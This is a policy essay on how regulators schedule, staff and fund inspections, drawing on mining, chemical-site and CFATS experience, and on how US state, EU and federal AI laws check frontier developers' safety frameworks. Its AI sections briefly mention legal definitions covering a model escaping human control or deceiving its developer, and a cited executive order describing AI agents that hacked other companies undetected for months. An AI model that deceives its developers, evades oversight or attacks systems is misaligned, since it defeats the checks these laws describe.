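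Now suppose the agency suspects two of the platforms. It assigns one visit at random between those two, giving each a 50 per cent chance of inspection, and the other among the remaining eight, giving each a 12.5 per cent chance. The suspected platforms now face an expected penalty of $2.85 million, more than the $2 million they would gain from the breach. The other eight are still not deterred. If the agency suspected the right platforms, it has gained two compliant ones at no extra cost.

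Regulators can also vary the penalty. The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on repeat offenders against its air pollution rules and marks them as high-priority violators. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated that without this escalation, and with fines held constant, damage from pollution would be 164 per cent higher. Kang and Silveira found that stopping regulators from tailoring penalties to each polluter would reduce compliance where violations do the most harm. Both results come from models of how polluters would respond to a policy nobody has tried, so the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their exact size.

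Targeting depends on good information, and at Upper Big Branch much of the information came from the company. The mine reported a lost-time injury rate of 5.8 in 2009, when the national rate was about 4. After the explosion, MSHA audited the records and put the true rate at 10.2. Miners feared losing their jobs, so none had complained to MSHA about conditions underground in nearly four years. An agency that sends inspectors in response to injury reports and complaints may therefore stay away from the companies that are best at suppressing them.

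Discretion also lets officials skip companies they have grown too friendly with. Keeping some visits random limits this favouritism and tests how well the agency chooses the rest. In Gujarat, the chosen visits found more extreme violators than the random ones, so the regulator was choosing better than chance. The researchers still judged the regulator's information on pollution to be poor and expected better monitoring to reduce emissions.

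### Fixed intervals under the Seveso rules

The European Union gives regulators some freedom over how often to inspect but sets a minimum. Its Seveso III Directive (2012) divides hazardous sites into two tiers by how much of each dangerous substance they hold. A site with 10 tonnes of chlorine is in the lower tier, and one with 25 tonnes is in the upper tier. Upper-tier operators must also write a safety report, which the authorities examine.

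Authorities must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years. They can set different intervals if they have systematically appraised the sites' hazards, taking into account the possible harm to people and the environment and each company's compliance record. A country can therefore inspect badly run sites more often and well-run sites less often, but it has to justify the choice.

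The directive also requires extra visits as soon as possible after serious complaints, accidents, near misses and breaches. If an inspection finds an important breach, another must follow within six months. The second visit matters because a company's first repair may not be good enough, as happened at the plant in Gujarat.

The Seveso rules allow much longer gaps between inspections than the American mining law and, unlike that law, do not ban advance notice. This makes some sense for chemical sites, where important faults such as corroded pipes develop over months or years and can't be hidden in an hour. It makes less sense for faults like a disconnected alarm, which a worker can reconnect before the inspector reaches the control room. The intervals are only maximums, so an authority can vary the date of its visits. If it always came in the same month, it would create the same problem as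 the air monitors.

### The inspector's working day

Inspectors do not always apply their checklists consistently. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2020) analysed thousands of food safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations if the previous place they visited had been bad or getting worse. A dirty kitchen seems to make inspectors more alert, so they inspect the next restaurant more strictly, whatever its condition.

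Inspectors also cited an average of 3.2 per cent fewer violations with each further visit of the day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. At that rate, the fourth restaurant of the day would receive about 9 per cent fewer citations than if the inspector had gone there first. Inspectors cited 5.1 per cent fewer violations on visits that risked running past the end of their shift. Likely reasons include tiredness and wanting to go home.

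Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported that better scheduling could prevent 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospital stays. These benefits have not been observed. They are extrapolated from missed citations to illnesses across the United States, and some extra citations, such as one for a cracked tile, would not prevent food poisoning.

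These effects are small compared with the effect of visiting a site at all, and they are easy to reduce. An agency can schedule the most dangerous site first, limit the number of visits per day and avoid starting a long inspection just before the shift ends. On an offshore platform, the last helicopter home may have the same effect as the end of a shift, so an overnight stay could be more useful than a second day trip.

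The influence of an inspector's previous visit is harder to remove through scheduling, because an agency can't send every inspector to a bad site first. But it can compare how many violations different inspectors find at similar sites, and be slightly more cautious about a clean report from a late or hurried visit.

### Matching the timing to the hazard

How often an inspector needs to come depends on how long a fault is visible before it becomes dangerous. If the timing of visits is unrelated to the fault, the chance of a visit during that period is its length divided by the interval between visits, up to a maximum of 1. If corrosion is visible for two years before a pipe bursts, at least one yearly visit will fall within that time. A fault visible for three months has a 25 per cent chance of coinciding with a yearly visit, but is certain to coincide with a quarterly one. An inspector can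 still be present and fail to notice a fault, as the resident inspector at Davis-Besse did.

More frequent visits are a poor way to catch sudden changes. If a company restarts equipment in a new way and the danger arises within two weeks, a yearly visit has about a 4 per cent chance of falling within those two weeks, and a quarterly visit about 15 per cent. Inspectors stationed at the site, as at American nuclear plants, could be there throughout, but few industries could afford them. Requiring the company to report the change beforehand is cheaper and lets an inspector come to check it. A yearly audit would have the same weakness at an AI company that released several new models a year.

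If a company can hide a fault whenever an inspector appears, the chance of a visit no longer matters, so concealment needs a different remedy. Forty spot inspections in 15 months did not reveal the normal state of Upper Big Branch. Fewer inspections might have revealed more if they had come without warning, some of them at night or at the weekend. Most hazardous sites have faults of all three kinds, so a regulator will usually need to combine the approaches in the table.

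| Hazard | Example | When to check | Should the company have notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decay | A corroding pipe, or a relief valve seizing with rust | At a fixed maximum interval, shorter than the time the fault takes to become dangerous | Usually harmless, and useful if the crew has to open equipment |
| Quick concealment | Air redirected towards an inspector, or drums of unapproved silicone | At random times, with continuous recording where an instrument can measure the hazard | No |
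| Sudden change of operation | A restart after repairs, or a new chemical process | Before the change takes effect, and again soon afterwards | The company has to notify the inspector |

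## How many inspectors are needed and what they must know

Once a regulator has decided how often to visit, it can work out how many inspectors it needs:

inspectors = (sites × visits a year × inspector-days per visit) ÷ field days per inspector per year

Two inspectors who spend four days on a platform use eight inspector-days. Field days are the days an inspector has left for visits after leave, training and office work.

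Suppose a regulator oversees 120 gas platforms and wants to send two inspectors to each one twice a year, for four days per visit including travel. Each visit takes 8 inspector-days, so the regulator needs 120 × 2 × 8 = 1,920 inspector-days a year. Out of about 260 weekdays a year, an inspector might spend 35 on leave and holidays, 15 on training, and 110 on reading plans, writing reports and following up old findings. That leaves 100 field days, so the regulator needs 19.2 inspectors, or 20 in practice.

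Field days are easy to overestimate. A regulator that assumed 200 of them would hire 10 inspectors and manage only half the visits.

The regulator also needs posts for trainees. If two of the 20 inspectors leave each year and a replacement needs 18 months before inspecting alone, the regulator will have about three trainees at any time (2 × 1.5), so it needs 23 posts. If four leave each year, it needs 26. Both figures are optimistic, because experienced inspectors must take time away from visits to teach the trainees.

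### A programme that checked approved security plans

The US Department of Homeland Security struggled with this kind of workload for years. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, it approved a security plan for each high-risk chemical site and then inspected the site against that plan. The programme dealt with terrorism rather than accidents, but inspectors checked compliance much as they would for a safety plan.

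The department first had to find the sites, so it listed 322 chemicals and required any site holding more than a set amount of one to report it. The threshold was 10,000 pounds for butane but only 15 pounds for oxygen difluoride, which a terrorist could use as a weapon. About 40,000 sites sent in information. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), the department had rated about 4,400 of them high-risk by January 2013 and placed about 3,500 of these in a final risk tier. Tier 1, the most dangerous, had 117 sites, tier 2 had 406, tier 3 had 1,040 and tier 4 had 1,932.

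The number of sites was uncertain because the department relied on what companies reported. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015) estimated that 44 per cent of the sites that could release a toxic cloud had misreported how far it could spread. One site reported 0.9 miles when the correct distance was 2.4. The department thought the errors had probably affected the ratings of at most 85 sites, while GAO said the number could be from two to 543.

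Each high-risk site wrote a plan to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, background checks and computer security. Companies could choose any measures that the department judged sufficient to meet the standards. Staff reviewed the plan, inspectors visited to see whether it matched the site, and the department then approved it. Inspectors could check compliance only after approval, so every site needed at least one visit before its first compliance check.

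### The backlog of plans

In November 2011 the programme's director wrote in an internal memo, which later leaked, that the department had not approved a single plan, that the programme could not hire people with the skills it needed, and that its review process was too complicated. Reviewers had no guidance, so they treated the 18 standards as a checklist, although companies were supposed to be free to meet them in different ways. The department then tried sending each plan to one specialist after another, but thousands of plans had to pass through a single quality reviewer. In July 2012 it switched to teams whose members reviewed different parts of a plan at the same time.

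The new teams had approved 18 plans by the end of 2012. About 3,120 were still waiting for review, and officials expected to approve 30 to 40 a month. GAO reported that the work would take seven to nine years at that rate. The estimate left out about 900 sites that did not yet have a final tier.

*Implementation of Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (Congressional Research Service, April 2014) warned that inspectors might have to start reinspecting approved sites before the Department of Homeland Security had finished approving the rest. *Chemical Facility Security*, another Congressional Research Service report, listed the availability of inspectors among the likely causes of delay.

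The work then sped up. During 2014 the department approved 80 to 100 plans a month, and by April 2015 GAO expected it to clear the 929 plans still waiting within 9 to 12 months. Officials credited changes such as smaller inspection teams, phone calls to prepare sites for a visit, and shared documents for similar sites owned by one company. About 600 sites had also dropped out of the programme. The department eventually cleared the backlog, according to GAO.

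Most of these changes reduced the number of inspector-days each site needed, which can help as much as hiring. But in one of these changes, inspectors began helping companies edit their plans during visits, and an inspector who helped write a clause may be slower to notice later that it is inadequate.

Congress offered another shortcut in the *Protecting and Securing Chemical Facilities from Terrorist Attacks Act of 2014*. Owners of sites in tiers 3 and 4, about 85 per cent of the total, could skip the full review if they certified, under penalty of perjury, that their plans met the standards. This shifts work from approving plans to inspecting sites, because a compliance visit may be the first time an official looks closely at the plan.

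### The first compliance inspections

Compliance inspections began in September 2013, more than six years after the department issued its rules. The department had already devoted about $442 million to the programme by the end of the 2012 fiscal year. By April 2015 inspectors had checked 83 of the 1,727 sites with approved plans, or about 5 per cent.

GAO examined the first 69 completed inspection reports and found that 34 sites, almost half, had missed the deadline for at least one measure in their plans. The inspected sites may not have been typical, because the department had meant to approve plans for the most dangerous sites first. A single late measure was also enough to put a site out of compliance.

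The department could order a site to comply, fine it up to $25,000 a day if it ignored the order, or shut it down, but it did none of these at the 34 sites. Inspectors recommended enforcement at one site, and officials decided against it. Inspectors also recommended a return visit at that site and 12 others, but neither step at the remaining 21. Sites received between three weeks and a year of extra time. Officials said working with companies was more productive than punishing them, but they had no written procedure for deciding how much extra time to give a site or for making sure it did the work.

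The programme's published results could also hide these lapses, and adding inspectors would not have fixed that. Officials counted a planned measure as complete once its deadline had passed, and they did not correct the figure if an inspector later found the measure missing.

Inspections later became much more common. According to GAO, the department had completed 3,553 by May 2018, or about 1,100 a year after April 2015. The programme had 136 field inspectors in July 2019 and about 3,300 sites in February 2020, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, GAO's 2020 report on the programme's computer security work. Visiting each site every two years, as officials said they intended, would take 1,650 visits a year, or about 12 for each inspector. If an inspector has 100 field days a year, each visit can use about eight inspector-days.

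If the number of inspectors was similar between 2015 and 2018, each completed only about eight compliance inspections a year, and inspecting every site once would have taken three years. Inspectors also had to advise companies, and to visit sites before the department approved their plans, so a workload calculation that counts only compliance visits will underestimate how many inspectors are needed.

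### The end of the programme

The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported that the House of Representatives had voted 409–1 to extend it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. By then the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the same department, ran the programme. Its roughly 100 inspectors switched to a voluntary advice programme, and a union official who was also an inspector was unsure they would all keep their jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

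In September 2026 GAO's *Chemical Security* described the programme as discontinued. CISA can no longer require companies to report their chemicals, follow their security plans or accept the programme's inspections, so companies decide for themselves how much security they need. GAO wanted to study the old inspection records, but CISA no longer keeps them in a form that GAO considered reliable. This makes it hard to find out whether compliance improved after those first 69 sites.

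The lapse also ended a check that private auditors could not have taken over. CISA says it had been comparing about 9,000 names a month with the government's terrorist watchlist. Companies can't see the watchlist, and the department considers this vetting a job for government. The programme found 13 people on the list among the roughly 500,000 it checked.

### What inspectors have to know

CFATS inspectors needed broad knowledge. The 2014 Act barred the department from rejecting a plan just because it included or lacked a particular security measure. Inspectors therefore had to judge whether each company's own combination of guards, alarms and locks was good enough, at sites as different as university laboratories and chlorine plants.

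Computer security was especially difficult. Many sites had connected the systems that control their pumps and valves to their office networks, so an attacker who got into the company's email might be able to cause a chemical release. Two specialist analysts at headquarters supported the programme's 136 inspectors, which was one analyst for every 1,650 sites. The main guidance on meeting the standards dated from 2009. GAO found gaps in the inspectors' computer security training and in the programme's planning for the staff this work required.

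An agency should therefore calculate its workload separately for each specialism. Suppose a quarter of the 240 platform visits in the earlier example each need a control software specialist for two days. That is 120 days a year, so an agency with one such specialist would be 20 days short. If that specialist left, the agency could do none of this work, even if it had 20 excellent valve inspectors.

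Experienced people can leave much faster than an agency can replace them. The number of CISA staff actively working on chemical security fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, which is 25 per cent of the authorised posts. These figures include analysts and coordinators as well as former inspectors. If Congress revived the programme for the 3,200 sites it last covered, and all 52 people became inspectors, each would need to make about 31 visits a year instead of 12. The NRC's recent staff losses pose a similar problem.

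Companies told GAO they missed CISA staff who knew their sites. When an illegal campfire spread to one company's fence, its CISA contact quickly brought together the police, the fire service and the railway company that owned the land next door. Companies also said they had been able to discuss weaknesses with these contacts without fear of sanctions. This probably helped CISA learn about problems, although a company would also welcome a contact who was too lenient.

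CISA's recent staff losses came from government cuts, so higher pay would not have prevented most of them. Pay matters more when companies try to hire inspectors away, because a company that uses valves benefits from someone who knows how they fail and what the regulator looks for.

Suppose training an inspector costs $300,000, including colleagues' time, and the inspector then works alone for three years before joining a company. Training has cost the agency $100,000 per year of useful work. If paying an extra $30,000 a year after training kept the inspector for six years, that figure would fall to $50,000, and the agency would save $20,000 a year after covering the raise. This works only if the agency's pay rules allow the increase and people are leaving for money. Some would leave anyway because of the travel or because they don't want to move house, a long-standing difficulty for nuclear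 inspectors.

### Taxes, licence fees and charges per visit

Congress paid for CFATS through the department's budget, whereas the nuclear industry covers most of the NRC's costs through fees. A regulator can also charge a company for each visit. The funding method can affect which sites inspectors visit.

If each of the platform regulator's 23 posts costs $250,000 a year, including travel and overheads, the total is $5.75 million. Taxpayers could cover this, but the regulator would have to compete with other public services for money each year. Charging each of the 120 platforms an equal licence fee of about $48,000 a year would provide a steady income. But if 30 platforms closed, the regulator would lose a quarter of that income, and the older platforms still operating might need more inspection than before.

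A charge per visit would be about $24,000, so a well-run platform that inspectors visited once a year would pay that amount, while a badly run one visited four times would pay $96,000. This gives companies a small extra reason to follow their plans, but it also gives the regulator a financial reason to make unnecessary visits and may discourage companies from asking for help with a problem. It might be fairer to cover routine visits with a licence fee and charge separately only for visits that a breach makes necessary. The US offshore regulator already does something similar when it orders an extra audit at a company's expense.

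Funding inspectors through fees does not guarantee that they will stay, as the proposed cuts to the NRC's staff show. CFATS inspectors were still on the payroll when their authority to inspect expired, so a permanent law would have helped a programme like CFATS more than a different source of money.

The available figures don't allow a fair comparison between the cost of a government inspection and a private one. The $442 million spent on CFATS over six fiscal years comes to roughly $21,000 per year for each of about 3,500 sites. An auditor's fee covers only the audit, while the CFATS money paid for screening 40,000 sites and reviewing plans. None of it paid for compliance inspections, which had not started.

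### Do private auditors relieve a shortage?

In the 2014 Act, Congress also let the department use private inspectors, but a government supervisor had to help assign each inspection and oversee the inspector in the field. Only the department could decide whether a site complied. It had to set standards for training, experience and conflicts of interest, and private inspectors needed qualifications comparable to those of government inspectors.

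In June 2015 officials told GAO they had no plans to use private inspectors but might consider it later. It is unclear whether they ever did, though GAO's 2026 account of the programme describes the agency's own inspectors making the visits. The department used contractors for the technical review of plans, but government staff made the decisions.

The platform example shows how much of government inspectors' time private inspectors might save. Suppose private inspectors make all 240 visits, and for each visit a government inspector spends two days assigning the work, reading the report and deciding what to do. Suppose also that the agency sends its own staff back to some sites, and that each of these checks takes eight inspector-days.

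| Arrangement | Agency days per visit | Agency inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency makes every visit | 8 | 20 |
| Private inspectors; nearly all sites pass; agency back-checks 10 per cent | 2.8 | 7 |
| Private inspectors; nearly all sites pass; agency back-checks 44 per cent | 5.5 | 14 |
| Private inspectors; half the sites fail and the agency revisits them; it back-checks 10 per cent of the rest | 6.4 | 16 |

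The 44 per cent is the back-check rate required to keep auditors honest in the earlier deterrence example. In the last row, the share of non-compliant sites is roughly that found in the first CFATS inspections, and the agency is assumed to have to collect its own evidence before it can act, as the FDA does after a private inspector's report. Private inspectors therefore save much more public time where companies already comply than where many do not.

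Using independent auditors increases the total number of specialists needed. The private firms need 20 inspectors, as many as the agency would have needed, and the agency still needs 7 to 16 of its own. The industry already had too few experts to fill 20 posts, and it now has to fill 27 to 36. If the firms pay better, they may recruit from the agency, leaving it less able to supervise them.

Private firms ease the shortage only if they bring in people the agency could not have hired, such as retired engineers who want part-time work or specialists based abroad. They can also help with a temporary surge in work. When the department had 3,120 plans waiting, it needed many more reviewers for a few years and would have had little work for them afterwards. Compliance visits continue for as long as a site operates, so an agency that relies on private inspectors for them has to pay for supervision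 every year.

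## What AI laws require and who checks it

Several governments now require frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the governments differ on who should check compliance. A developer can usually rewrite its framework and explain the change afterwards, whereas an offshore operator has to ask its regulator before it starts testing a relief valve every nine months instead of every six.

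### What a safety framework contains

A typical framework lists the catastrophes the company worries about, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The company promises stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a threshold. These might be filters on the model's answers or tighter security around its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The framework also sets out who in the company makes these decisions. An offshore safety case has similar parts, but it describes one platform with fixed equipment, while a framework has to cover models that the company hasn't built yet.

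The AI company Anthropic's framework committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the framework in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one overtake it. An offshore operator could make a similar argument about the cost of valve tests, but it would have to persuade the regulator before changing how often it tests them.

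### How much the companies have promised

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could raise their scores substantially without inventing new methods.

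The researchers concluded that independent oversight was largely absent from the 12 frameworks. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

Vague wording in the companies' safety plans would make compliance hard for anyone to check. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor can establish whether a company ran a test before releasing a model, but can hardly show that it broke a promise to consider something. All 12 companies also scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, which makes it difficult to check whether their plans are adequate.

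The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also depend on the researchers' judgement and predate Anthropic's rewrite. The larger change since December 2025 is that California's law now requires the biggest developers to follow their own frameworks.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in 2026. It applies mainly to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a database of AI legislation, each of these companies must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously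 injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a weapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful supervision, or the model's escape from human control.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its weights and its use of third parties to assess risks. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or require the company to use third parties, but when the company releases a model, it must disclose how far third parties were involved. The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

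No official is responsible for routinely checking whether the company keeps its promises. Developers send summaries of certain risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually every three months, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The office must review the incident reports, but SB 53 does not require it to inspect the companies. Evidence of a broken promise is therefore likely to come from the company itself, journalists or employees. If employees who work on these risks report a violation to the attorney general, the law protects them from retaliation. That protection is useful, but the miners at Upper Big Branch stayed silent, so a regulator can't safely treat a lack of complaints as a sign of compliance.

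Only the attorney general can sue for a fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Suppose this company skips a round of tests and releases a model two weeks early. It earns about $19 million in an average two weeks. If the early release raises that by 6 per cent, the company gains more than the maximum fine for one violation. Even if it were sure to be caught, the fine would not deter it unless it also feared damage to its reputation, lawsuits or fines for several violations. Stelling and colleagues add that it is unclear what counts as breaking a framework, which makes a fine less certain.

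### New York's RAISE Act

New York chose a government body to check compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

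When Hochul signed the original act, Government Technology reported that this office would assess large developers and publish a report every year, and that the attorney general could sue companies. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's powers to make and enforce rules as broad.

This office is the closest that the three state laws come to an agency inspector. It doesn't depend on developers for contracts, and it can connect what it learns at different companies. Its value will depend on whether it examines the companies' records and tests or mostly reads what they publish. A small office that only reads frameworks would be like the FAA staff who could check Boeing's paperwork but struggled to judge its engineering. Few companies are large enough for the act to cover, so the workload may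 be manageable, but examining each one takes specialists whom those companies are also trying to hire.

### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers do not have to have a framework or hire an auditor until a year later.

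The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on frameworks. That section includes the duty to follow the framework, so if a framework calls for a security review before each release, the auditor has to find out whether the reviews took place. The act does not require the auditor to decide whether the reviews were strict enough to keep the risk acceptably low.

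The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Some of these restrictions are sensible, because stolen model weights could cause a catastrophe. But an auditor without copies or full notes will find it hard to show a second checker, or a court, how they reached a conclusion.

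The auditor's report, signed by the lead auditor, states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act guarantees officials only a version with redactions, even if they ask to see the report. The US offshore regulator, by contrast, receives the audit findings and a plan for fixing each fault.

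The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have an audit and failing to follow the framework. An auditor's honest report of a serious deviation from the framework could therefore lead directly to a lawsuit against the client who paid for the audit.

### Who can audit a frontier developer

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards. It must also have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. The act does not require the auditor to have a licence, limit how many years it can keep a client, or stop it from taking a job with the client afterwards.

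A ban on fees that depend on the result gives limited protection, because the hope of being hired again was enough to get clean reports from auditors in Gujarat without a bonus. SB 315 provides for no back-checks, which leaves b in the auditor's truth-telling condition (b × L > F) close to zero. Its fines apply to developers, so an auditor who signs a false report mainly risks damage to their reputation and any penalties under other laws. The fees at stake could be large. If a specialist firm audits three frontier developers for similar fees, losing one would cost it a third of its income from those audits.

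James and Chase Malackowski, who founded a company that sells AI assurance, argue in an opinion article in The Korea Times that the law calls for a profession that does not yet exist. Accounting firms know how to audit a company against its own controls but need to add expertise in frontier models. AI evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models rather than vouch for compliance, and many have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis say Illinois forbids such relationships. The act's wording is narrower. It rules out a financial interest in the other party, and a past research project may not count as one.

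The Malackowskis stand to gain from demand for a new auditing profession, but the gap they describe is visible in the law's text. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI backed the law. The companies may sincerely want outside scrutiny, but they may also have backed the law because of how much control they keep over who audits them.

Illinois requires each large developer to pay its share of the state's costs of administering the act. The emergency management agency could use this money to hire specialists to read the audit reports closely, but without the unredacted versions they would have trouble telling a careful audit from a careless one.

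### California's verification organizations and auditor registry

California has regulated AI auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 allows the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

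SB 813 is voluntary for developers. Its chaptered text states that no company has to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit to operate in California (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A company that does hire one may pay it at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings. The agency must develop procedures for suspending or removing an organization for reasons such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Each organization must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The report does not have to include what the organization found at any company.

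Developers' main legal reason to buy an audit is that they might be sued. If someone claims that an AI system harmed them, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have required courts to presume that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the injured person could prove otherwise. That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to get certified and an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and the enacted version weakens both incentives.

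AB 1405 imposes mandatory requirements on auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit in California must be registered. A covered audit examines the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it is mostly a compliance check. Designation under SB 813, by contrast, depends on skill in assessing the risks themselves. Registered auditors can't evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years (Mondaq, 2026). They also can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months.

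The rule on auditors going to work for their clients became weaker as the bill progressed. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an early version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law stops them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor can therefore hope for an offer the week after signing the report. The EPA's two-year ban for chemical plant auditors addresses this temptation.

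The public will be able to report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor who is removed would lose every covered client in California. But the auditor gives the report to the company, and the digest of the law mentions no routine repeat checks of audits, so the agency may seldom learn that a report was false.

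Illinois requires audits but currently has no register of auditors. California will have one, though it does not currently require frontier developers to have audits. A developer could choose a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit, but Illinois gives it no particular reason to.

On 18 September 2026, Newsom set earlier deadlines for this work in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The criteria for verification organizations are now due by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and the register must open by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029. The date when registration becomes compulsory hasn't changed, because the statute sets it. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, including stationing verification organizations inside the largest developers.

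It also asked whether the state should widen its definition of a critical safety incident. Under the current definition, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, causes more than $1 billion in damage, or involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Newsom's order cites AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months. A developer might not have to report such an attack if nobody was hurt and the damage was below $1 billion.

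Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and that other states and possibly Congress would follow. If she is right, California's standards for auditors could matter well beyond the state.

### The European Commission's powers

On paper, the European Union has the strongest public checker of AI models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the extra duties for models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their safety frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The office does not have to approve a framework before the company releases a model, so even in the EU a framework is not an approved safety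 plan.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also appoint experts to do the evaluation, but they must be independent of all AI developers. As in Gujarat's reformed system, the company does not choose its examiner. The examiner can also look beyond the company's promises and test how dangerous the model is.

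European fines are far larger than those in the American states. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

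However, the act sets no minimum number of evaluations, whereas the EU's Seveso rules set one for inspections of chemical sites. If a developer thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of an evaluation that uncovers a breach, a €600 million fine counts as only €6 million in the deterrence formula. The Commission needs enough specialists to make an evaluation a realistic prospect and to know which models to examine first.

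### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it.

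A voluntary accord can still change behaviour. Peer pressure through INPO, the nuclear industry's own reviewer, changed how power companies behaved. But AI developers compete far more fiercely than those companies did, and one that quietly weakens its audits may gain an advantage. Even INPO needed the government to shut down the Peach Bottom plant to get its way there, and the accord contains no comparable threat.

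The proposed FRONTIER Act would give an outside reviewer a wider job than the Illinois auditor has. The reviewer would judge whether a developer's safety plan is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it. For example, a plan might allow the release of any model that scores below 50 per cent on a test of its ability to help make a biological weapon. If a new model scored 45 per cent, an auditor checking only compliance would record that the company had followed its plan, but a reviewer who also checks adequacy could object that the test is too easy or that a model scoring 45 per cent is already dangerous.

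For a gas platform, the regulator would have examined that threshold before accepting the plan. No American regulator does this for AI companies, so without an adequacy check an audit may confirm only that a company has met a standard it set too low. Adequacy is a matter of judgement, though, which makes it harder to back-check. A reviewer could pass off leniency as honest disagreement about whether 45 per cent is dangerous. The reviewer's independence from the developer therefore matters even more than in a compliance check.

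| Measure | When it applies | What the checker examines | Who checks | Who pays for the check | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Whether the developer publishes and follows its framework | No routine checker | Nobody, unless the developer chooses to hire evaluators | Attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
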